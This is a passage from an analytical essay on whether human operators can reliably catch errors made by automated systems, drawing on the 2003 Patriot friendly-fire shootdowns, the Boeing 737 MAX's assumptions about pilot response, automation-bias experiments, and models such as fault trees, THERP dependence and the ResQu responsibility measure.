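On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier. In Hawley's account, interference between radar signals had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that his batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. While searching for the nonexistent missile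 with its own seeker, the interceptor found the jet.

Central Command's summary gives a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

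The accounts conflict over what the radars had detected and what the order meant, but in both, a person's action released the weapon. If Hawley is right, that person did not know it would. A test confirming that missiles launched only after a human action would not have revealed this problem, because the person must also understand that the action gives consent to fire.

The second battery's matching report added confidence but little independent evidence, because two radars of the same type, running similar software in the same interference, can easily make the same mistake.

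| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Firing mode | Disputed: the British account implies a crew launch, Hawley blames automatic mode | Automatic, with launchers on standby, according to Hawley |
| Software's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What the crews could see | A missile symbol, no IFF reply, and little of the wider air picture | A missile track that a second battery seemed to confirm |
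| Time | About a minute | Seconds between the two batteries' reports |
| Human act before launch | The crew launched, according to the Ministry of Defence | An order to make launchers ready (Hawley) or to fire (Central Command) |

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. On the board's view, the crew in the F/A-18 case failed to veto the engagement as well as mistakenly approving it, although the chance to veto came after launch, when they had the least reason to use it.

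### Base rates and remedies

Patriot did its main job well. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The radars of the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

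Under these conditions, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose the radars observed friendly aircraft two million times, the software mistook one in a million of these observations for a missile, and it also detected nine real missiles. Two of the 11 missile alarms, or almost one in five, would have been false. These figures are invented, but they match Hawley's count, in which two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Operators deciding whether to trust an alarm need to know what share of missile alarms are real. If they learn instead that the software is right 99.9999 per cent of the time, they will naturally trust it.

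The official remedies aimed to give crews better information and more control. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4 identification, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted air defence systems to share a common picture of the sky, since a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended more operator oversight of major system actions, with new software, displays and training to support it.

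British recommendations dealt more with the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reported that the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and wanted cockpit warnings for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The inquiry had also criticised the broad missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the crews' training, but because these were the US Army's responsibility, the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up.

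During the war, the Air Force's much blunter remedy was to withdraw Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley thinks this "took Patriot out of the fight", because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. No further missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence.

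The Army later added oversight to its engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. When Hawley wrote, the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar incidents occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

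The 737 MAX is a useful comparison because its hazard assessment included a written assumption about people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS in each crash.

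The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, examined Boeing's original safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. The company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the control column, promptly re-trim the aircraft, and follow memorised procedures if necessary. US certification guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions.

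Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report. Yet one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly to an unwanted nose-down movement, so that it would mean extra work and a smaller safety margin. It therefore classified the failure as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing's assumption made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher and allowed the system to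 depend on one sensor.

Under the US military standard, expecting an operator to intervene lowers the probability assigned to a mishap but not its severity. Boeing assigned a lower severity because it expected pilots to intervene successfully, which reduced the analysis its engineers had to do.

Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by reproducing the stabiliser movement, but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The real crews had to deal with both. From shortly after take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down, pausing when the pilots corrected it and restarting a few seconds later. On the Indonesian flight, the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric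 trim, as the procedure required, but could not turn the manual trim wheel against the aerodynamic load. They later restored power, and MCAS activated once more.

The NTSB examined how crews' responses to several alarms at once differed from what the assessment assumed. It did not analyse whether the pilots had acted well. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) noted that FAA guidance had given manufacturers no clear direction on such combinations. The board made seven recommendations. It wanted the MAX and other aircraft types reassessed with all the relevant alerts included, and the design, procedures or training changed where pilots might not act as assumed. It also wanted the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019) for checking assumptions about pilots, and to write them into its rules.

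By the time the FAA let the MAX fly again in 2020, Boeing had changed the aircraft as well as the pilot training. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots still need to recognise a failure, but how fast they do it now matters much less.

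### Experiments on catching machine errors

Accident investigators know what happened when people failed, but seldom how often people succeed. Measuring that requires experiments, in which researchers count every machine error.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants, who used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. They caught about 33 per cent of its misses when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the gauges did very well in either case.

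The operator of the hypothetical air defence gun had to stop more than 80 per cent of wrong engagements to lower its risk from High to Serious. A catch rate of 33 per cent would leave the risk at High, and one of 82 per cent would only just lower it. This is only an illustration, since students watching engine gauges are not gun crews. But the same kind of people doing the same task had the lower catch rate when the machine behaved more steadily, and engineers usually try to make weapons behave steadily.

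Later researchers called the tendency to rely too much on a machine automation bias, and distinguished two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Many also followed a wrong prompt from the aid, although gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

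Their follow-up with Rosenblatt, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), tested two remedies that armed forces often propose. Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as individuals, so adding a second crew member did not help. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That should worry anyone who relies on a veto, because a misclassification usually sets off no fault alarm.

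Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Kahn extended the study of automation bias to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly tested also affected how much people relied on it. The study measures the attitudes and choices of the general public, and few participants had ever operated a weapon.

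In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would defer to a robot in a simulated drone operation. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which kind a target was, and then heard the robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in a majority of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. The brief images made participants unsure of what they had seen, so some deference was reasonable. A crew with a second sensor would have better reason to disagree, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such sensor and had to judge an ambiguous track with the machine's answer already on the screen.

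None of these experiments can show how often operators would catch a real weapon's failures. The participants were mostly civilians with little training and no fear of being hit, and the experimenters made the machines fail far more often than a fielded weapon should. Rarer failures would probably make people less watchful, while training would help them. To measure the catch rate for its weapon, a programme has to test its own crews on its own console, with failures they do not expect.

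### Can better supervision prevent these accidents?

One school thinks that no supervisor can prevent every accident. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex, with parts that interact in ways operators can't see, and tightly coupled, with no slack to stop one failure from quickly causing the next. John Borrie applied this to weapons in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He argued that pairing people with machines would not be enough on its own to prevent unintended harm. Automation can add to operators' mental workload while leaving them with a poorer grasp of what the machine is doing.

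Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. The damage it can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long the correction takes. Even with a supervised weapon there is some delay, because the operator must notice the failure and work out what to do. A Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so it would fire 300 rounds if an operator took four seconds to stop it. Scharre thinks better design, testing and training can reduce the risk but never remove it.

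His preferred safeguard is human approval of each engagement, which he calls a natural fail-safe. It limits the damage from a runaway weapon because the machine must wait for approval after each shot. It gives less protection when the machine's assessment of the situation is wrong and the person shares it.

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile during an attack from Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the ship passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the captain decided to fire. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not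 hear them.

The Navy's inquiry blamed the captain's decision and found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable and traced it partly to rushed training and failed equipment. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting software in its ships' Aegis combat system, including an identification fault that affected the wider fleet.

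The other school insists that accidents are avoidable. Its members point to organisations such as nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control centres, which run hazardous systems for years with few accidents. They attribute this to experienced operators, a habit of looking for small errors, and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem act on it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared Patriot with Aegis and linked the Navy's better record to its doctrine and training. The *Gettysburg* incident, about a month after they published, weakens the idea that the Navy had solved the problem. But it is hardly a fair test of good training, because the crew had had little recent practice in its carrier group.

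Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, criticizes both schools for starting their analysis after the weapon is in service. He traces the Patriot shootdowns to a development process in which contractors did not have users evaluate the system until its design was nearly fixed. Exercises had revealed the identification problem before the shootdowns, but nobody had fixed it.

Ding's other naval case suggests how much a display can matter. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as an attacker would. The display had no indicator for the rate of change of altitude, so sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers refused, partly because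 display space was limited. Because the crew misreported correct data, the case also shows that more human involvement doesn't always make a weapon safer.

Hawley agrees partly with each side. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, and thinks reliable supervision of a complex automated system is often "an unreasonable performance expectation". He also thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Yet he supports using automated weapons to defend against attacks by large numbers of missiles, where a crew that intervened too much would be overwhelmed. He wants users to accept that the system is fallible and to train on difficult cases so they can learn when to trust it.

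Much of this disagreement depends on how much time the threat allows. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and on the British evidence a slower decision would probably have saved the aircraft. Against an aircraft or a suspected anti-radiation missile, an armed force can sometimes give its crew more time, although a crew that waits may lose its radar if the threat is real. Better displays and stricter criteria would help the crew use that time well. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for a person to check each target, even with training and a better display. Safety then has to come from earlier measures, such as keeping friendly aircraft out of the area or narrowing what the software may classify as a missile. The same Patriot battery might need human approval for one kind of target and automatic fire for another, so it is essential that everyone on the crew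 knows which mode the battery is in.

### The interventions nobody counted

These accidents disprove any claim that operators always catch errors. They also show that a crew can follow its training and the rules and still fire on friendly aircraft, but they cannot establish how often operators fail.

Patriot crews in 2003 could have had almost any catch rate and still failed twice. If they saw only two false missiles and fired at both, they caught none. If they saw 20 and rejected 18, they caught 90 per cent, the rate assumed for the invented gun. An inquiry follows a shootdown, but a crew that correctly ignores a false track may have nothing to report.

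Some evidence suggests that such cases occurred. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot battery in Iraq, described operators seeing spurious missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. The Register (2004) recounted that a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" If that was a successful intervention, it is known only because a journalist was there, and the technician was not one of the operators whom a safety analysis would have credited.

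The 737 MAX has a better-documented example. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the aircraft that crashed on 29 October 2018 had suffered the same failure the evening before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. They reported the disagreeing instruments in the maintenance log, but not the shaking control column or their use of the switches. The engineers who prepared the aircraft for its next flight therefore did not know that pilots had needed to override its automatic trim.

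## Modelling the operator as a barrier against machine error

Records of operators catching a machine's errors are too incomplete to give a catch rate, so safety analysts usually build one from smaller estimates. They split the operator's job into steps, estimate the chance of success at each, and combine the estimates in a diagram. The arithmetic is simple, but finding good estimates is much harder, as is working out whether the operator tends to fail on the same tracks as the machine. All the figures below for the air defence gun are invented.

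### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a mishap and works back to its causes, which the analyst joins with gates. Under an AND gate, every event must happen to produce the one above it, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. The mishap at the top of the veto gun's tree is "the gun fires at a friendly helicopter". This happens only if the software labels the helicopter a missile and the veto fails, so an AND gate joins those two events. An OR gate joins the causes of the veto's failure: the operator doesn't notice the alert, notices it but misjudges the track, judges correctly but acts too late, or presses a button that doesn't work.

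An event tree runs forward from an initial error to its possible outcomes. Suppose the software mistakes 1 friendly track in 1,000 for a missile. The operator has a 0.9 chance of noticing the alert. An operator who notices has a 0.8 chance of judging the track correctly, and one who judges correctly has a 0.7 chance of stopping the gun in time. If the stop button always works, the operator would stop the gun in time in 504 of 1,000 such errors. In the other 496, the operator would miss the alert 100 times, misjudge the track 180 times and act too late 216 times.

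| What the operator does | Errors out of 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not notice the alert | 100 | The gun fires |
| Notices, but misjudges the track | 180 | The gun fires |
| Judges correctly, but acts too late | 216 | The gun fires |
| Stops the gun in time | 504 | The helicopter survives |

The operator catches 50.4 per cent of the errors, which leaves about 5 wrong engagements for every 10,000 friendly tracks. If the analysts had assumed that a trained operator catches 99 per cent, they would have recorded 1 for every 100,000, about one-fiftieth as many. The chance of failure at each of the three steps does not look alarming by itself, but to catch 99 per cent of errors the operator could fail at each step only about once in 300 attempts. The 50.4 per cent catch rate is also too low to reduce the helicopter hazard's risk level, which requires a rate above 80 per cent.

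Safety engineers also use fault trees to check how much authority a weapon's software has. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) set the probability of software failure to 1, because nobody can estimate it well, and calculated the resulting probability of a mishap. If the mishap is certain, nothing else prevents the harm when the software fails, and the software belongs in category 1. He assigned a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 to every hardware failure and 1 in 1,000 to every operator error. In his case study of a fictitious launcher, the probability of an inadvertent launch was about 1 in a million even with the software always failing, so he placed the software in category 2.

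Under Smith's rule of thumb, a result between 1 in 1,000 and 1 leaves unclear whether the software is in category 1 or 2. The veto gun's result is 0.496, well inside that range. With Smith's nominal operator, it would be 1 in 1,000, at the edge of category 2. The classification could therefore depend on a default value that nobody has checked against the gun's crew.

One of Smith's example trees has a more basic problem. In it, the software fails to display safety information and the operator fails to take the action that the information calls for. Smith gives the first failure a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 1 in 1,000, then multiplies them. But an operator who never receives the information has little reason to act, so the second probability should probably be close to 1. Multiplying along a branch is valid only if each probability takes account of the earlier failures.

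Smith recommends considering operator verification to reduce the software's autonomy, which can lower its category and the amount of analysis required, though he accepts that this is not always feasible. His trees for category 3 contain only hardware safeguards. He asks whether an operator who completes a command by mistake should count as a failure, but does not answer. For the approval gun, such a mistake would be the main human failure.

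### When the operator needs more than 8 seconds

If an operator needs 9 seconds on a particular track, their chance of acting in time is zero, so the product of the three chances is also zero, however good their judgement is. The figure of 0.7 is an average over fast and slow responses, and small changes to the console can alter it a great deal.

Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 7 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the logarithm of the time. Operators would then respond before the 8-second countdown ended about 70 per cent of the time. If a poorer console raised the median to 11 seconds, they would do so only about 10 per cent of the time. The catch rate would fall from 50 to 7 per cent, leaving about 9 wrong engagements per 10,000 friendly tracks, almost as many as with nobody at the console.

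A longer countdown helps up to a point. With the better console, a countdown of 10.5 seconds would let operators finish in about 95 per cent of cases and raise the catch rate to 68 per cent. Even with unlimited time, the catch rate would only reach 72 per cent, because operators would still overlook some alerts and misjudge some tracks. Every extra second also delays the shot at a real missile.

The model overstates the operator's performance in two ways. It treats each track separately, but if two alerts start together and the operator spends 7 seconds on the first, only 1 second is left for the second. It also keeps the chance of a correct judgement at 0.8 regardless of pace, although people can usually work faster by checking less.

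### Where human error figures come from

Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating how often people fail at defined tasks. It developed around nuclear power, where analysts need such figures to calculate accident risk. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst draws the job as an event tree, assigns a human error probability to each task, and combines the probabilities, much as in the gun's table.

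Good practice is to study the operator's job in detail before estimating error probabilities. In a procedure from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts first visit the plant, talk or walk through the job, and break it into tasks. They then assign probabilities, adjust them for the conditions that shape performance, assess whether one failure makes another more likely, and consider how people might recover from an error. A gun programme could follow the same steps at a prototype console.

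Human reliability models, however, draw on "relatively sparse data from actual experience", as Presley, Parry and colleagues put it, which invites scepticism when the models produce very low failure probabilities. SPAR-H, another nuclear method, uses a starting value of 1 in 1,000 for failing to carry out an action, the same as Smith's figure for an operator. A programme that applied this value to the gun without adjustment would assume that the operator catches 99.9 per cent of errors, even though diagnosing an ambiguous track in a few seconds is a very different task from carrying out a familiar step in a procedure.

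### Two operators who miss the same things

One remedy is to add a second operator. Suppose each operator misses 10 per cent of the software's errors, and either can stop the gun. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of errors get past both, so together they achieve the 99 per cent catch rate that looked implausible for one person.

In human reliability analysis, "dependence" means that one failure makes another more likely. THERP defines five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second person fails after the first has failed. In the formulas, *k* is the second person's ordinary chance of failure, here 0.1.

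| Dependence | Formula | Second operator misses, if the first has | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

With the software's error rate of 1 in 1,000, the two operators would let through 1 wrong engagement per 100,000 friendly tracks if they were independent, 2.3 if they were moderately dependent and 5.5 if they were highly dependent. At complete dependence, the second operator adds nothing. If both were like the operator in the event tree, who misses 49.6 per cent of errors, together they would catch 75 per cent if independent and 63 per cent if highly dependent, both below the 80 per cent needed to lower the risk level.

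Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and certain failure, with 5, 14.3 or 50 per cent of the weight on certain failure at the three intermediate levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

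Yang and Park estimated the weights from experiments. Student operators ran a start-up procedure on a nuclear plant simulator, and the researchers counted how often a participant who failed one action also failed a later one. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate relied on only one or two joint failures, and the list included no pairs without a joint failure, so it probably overstates typical dependence. In a preliminary regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different areas of the display.

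Both of the gun's operators might be looking at the same faulty display. Suppose the display misleads everyone in 5 per cent of the software's errors, and the operators fail independently in the rest. Each could still miss only 10 per cent of errors overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the dependence between them. Yet both would miss the same error in about 5.3 per cent of cases, close to THERP's figure for high dependence. A third operator at the same display would reduce this only to about 5.0 per cent. Giving the second operator a separate camera feed would help more than adding operators at the same display.

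THERP's levels measure how strongly two failures are linked without requiring the analyst to say why. The NRC has since developed a model, published in 2021, in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. For the gun, the analyst would ask how the first operator's silence affects the second, who may take it as a sign that somebody has already checked the track.

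### When the same conditions defeat the software and the operator

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each event given the events that point to it. It is convenient for representing shared causes. In a small network for the gun, "conditions" are either clear or degraded, for example by radar interference. Arrows run from "conditions" to both "the software misclassifies" and "the operator catches the error", and from those two to "wrong engagement".

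| | Clear | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of friendly tracks | 90% | 10% |
| Software misclassifies | 5 in 10,000 | 55 in 10,000 |
| Operator catches the error | 54% | 18% |
| Wrong engagements | 2.3 in 10,000 | 45 in 10,000 |

Averaged over all tracks, the software's error rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the operator's catch rate 50.4 per cent. But 55 per cent of the errors occur in degraded conditions, when the operator is least likely to catch them. The operator therefore catches only 34 per cent of the errors, and the gun wrongly engages 6.6 friendly tracks in 10,000 instead of the 5 that the averages would give.

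If testers in a trial insert false missile labels evenly across all conditions, they will measure a catch rate of 50 per cent and overestimate the protection the operator provides in service. They need to insert the errors in the conditions where the software tends to make them.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its possible causes. After a wrong engagement, the probability that conditions were degraded rises from 10 to 69 per cent, so an investigator would have good reason to look for interference before blaming the crew.

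### Switching the operator off

A Bayesian network describes which events tend to occur together. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of changing the system needs a structural causal model, in which an equation determines each variable's value. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

Let *L* be 1 if the software labels a track a missile and 0 if it doesn't. Let *S* be 1 if the operator's stop signal arrives in time, *A* be 1 if the operator approves, and *F* be 1 if the gun fires. The two designs then have different firing equations:

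Veto gun: *F* = *L* × (1 − *S*)

Approval gun: *F* = *L* × *A*

In further equations, *S* and *A* depend on the software's label, what the operator can see from other sources, and how alert the operator is. To test whether the operator is a controlling element, the analyst sets the operator to inactive, so that *S* and *A* are both 0 whatever is on the screen. The veto gun's equation then becomes *F* = *L*, so the gun fires at everything the software labels a missile, while the approval gun's becomes *F* = 0, so that gun never fires.

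In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the intervention on the veto gun is do(*S* = 0), which differs from observing that *S* was 0. An operator who could have stopped the gun but didn't may have looked at the track and found nothing wrong, so their inaction is some evidence about the target. The lack of a stop signal is not evidence about the target if an engineer has unplugged the button.

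Suppose the gun identifies 100 tracks as missiles, of which 80 are missiles and 20 are friendly aircraft. The operator stops about half of the wrong engagements and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the correct ones. The gun then engages about 86 tracks, of which about 10, or 12 per cent, are friendly. If the navy disconnects the override button, the gun engages all 100 tracks, of which 20 per cent are friendly.

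A navy that studied only the engagements without an override would find the gun wrong 12 per cent of the time. It might take this as the gun's own error rate and remove the operator. The true rate would then turn out to be 20 per cent, because the operator had been filtering errors out of the sample. To estimate the effect of removing the operator, analysts would have to rule out overrides in every engagement, for instance by replaying all 100 recorded tracks through the software with no stop signal.

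### Stopping the wrong shot

The fault tree includes only the operator's failures to prevent harm, but the operator also stopped 4 of the 80 engagements against real missiles. A complete analysis needs a second tree with "a missile gets through" at the top and pressing the button as one of the causes. The next section describes a method that treats harmful interventions and harmful inaction together from the start.

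Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on the share of alarms that are false. With 20 friendly aircraft in 100 alarms, the operator saves about 10 aircraft and lets 4 missiles through. If only 1 alarm in 100 were friendly, the operator would save about one aircraft and let through about 10 missiles in every 200 alarms. If letting a missile through did as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the veto would be worthwhile only when more than about 9 per cent of alarms were friendly. About 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in Iraq in 2003 were against friendly aircraft.

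A more suspicious operator would not necessarily be safer. Suppose training raised the catch rate to 70 per cent but also led the operator to stop 20 per cent of correct engagements. The break-even point would rise from 9 to 22 per cent. The veto would be easier to justify if another layer of defence might still destroy a missile that the gun did not engage, and harder to justify if the missile were heading for a crowded ship. The catch rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the veto makes the system safer.

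With the approval gun, hesitating for too long is enough to let a missile through.

### How much of the outcome comes from the operator?

An operator can have the power to decide every shot and still have no effect on the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed measuring the operator's effect as the share of the outcome that the machine's behaviour does not account for. They call this share causal responsibility, and distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility and from the duties an organisation assigns to the operator.

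The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An event that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For an outcome *Z* with possible values *z*, the entropy is

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*)

For a weapon that classifies tracks and leaves the final choice to a human, let *Y* be the machine's classification and *Z* whether the weapon engages. The score is

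Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the engagement that remains once the machine's classification is known. The score is 0 if the classification fully determines what the weapon will do, and 1 if it provides no information about it.

Suppose the approval gun's software labels half of all tracks as missiles, and the operator approves 90 per cent of those. The gun engages 45 per cent of all tracks, so H(*Z*) is 0.993 bits. Tracks with another label have no uncertainty, because the gun never engages them. Tracks labelled as missiles have an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. The average is 0.235 bits, and dividing by 0.993 gives a score of 24 per cent.

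| Share of missile labels the operator approves | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% |

An operator who approves everything has complete formal control, because the gun never fires if the operator is set to inactive. Yet the gun engages exactly the tracks it would have engaged with no approval step, and the operator's score is zero. Rejecting one label in a hundred raises the score only to 4 per cent.

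Another measure, the "pivotality" model described by Douer and Meyer, gives this operator the highest possible score. It defines a person's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. An approval is already decisive, since the gun would not have fired without it, so *N* is 0 and the score is 1. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for designing systems because it is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over many uncertain future events. An approval button can guarantee a high score on pivotality but not on the other measure.

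ResQu also does not measure whether the operator's decisions are good, a weakness that matters for safety. An operator who tossed a coin to decide on each missile label would score 62 per cent. An operator who checked every track against a second radar and found the software right each time would score zero, as would one who never looked at the tracks.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a schematic autonomous weapon, assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. They measured accuracy as the number of standard deviations between the typical readings for targets and non-targets. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human on this scale, the human's score fell below 20 per cent, and at three times as good it was close to zero. When both were equally good it was 40 to 60 per cent, and when both were equally poor it was 60 to 80 per cent, because the human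 has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

In their example, an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it get the same score. Their model leaves out time, so the designs differ only in which choice requires the operator to act. This would be a serious omission for the 8-second gun. An operator who reaches the right decision after 9 seconds has failed under the veto design but has only delayed the shot under the approval design. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the omission and suggest adding time in future work.

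### Testing the model on people

The operator in these calculations uses every piece of information perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests how real people compare. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors and decided whether a rectangle on a screen came from a group of longer, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. A red or green signal showed how a classifier had labelled the item. The experiment varied how well the participants and the classifier could tell the groups apart.

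| Participant's ability | Classifier's ability | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order of the four groups correctly, but was far off for poor judges with a good classifier. These participants should have followed the signal almost every time. Instead, they overestimated their own ability and contributed more to the outcome than was optimal under the model. They did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles.

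A second experiment, with 30 students who were all poor judges, produced nearly the same gap. The model predicted a score of 12 per cent, and the students scored 43 per cent. The same students also used an equally capable classifier with a much lower threshold for calling an item defective. It caught almost every defect, but about half of its red signals were false alarms. The model predicted that people would rely on this classifier much less, and they did. They scored 85 per cent, against a prediction of 73 per cent.

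The students trusted the machine too little, whereas participants in the automation bias experiments often trusted it too much. The conditions may explain some of the difference. The students had 50 practice trials with each classifier, learned after every decision whether they had been right, and saw each rectangle for 30 seconds. A gun crew would have 8 seconds and might never find out what it had shot at. Even so, the experiments support the idea that people's ability relative to the machine's affects how much they contribute.

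### Low contribution and blame

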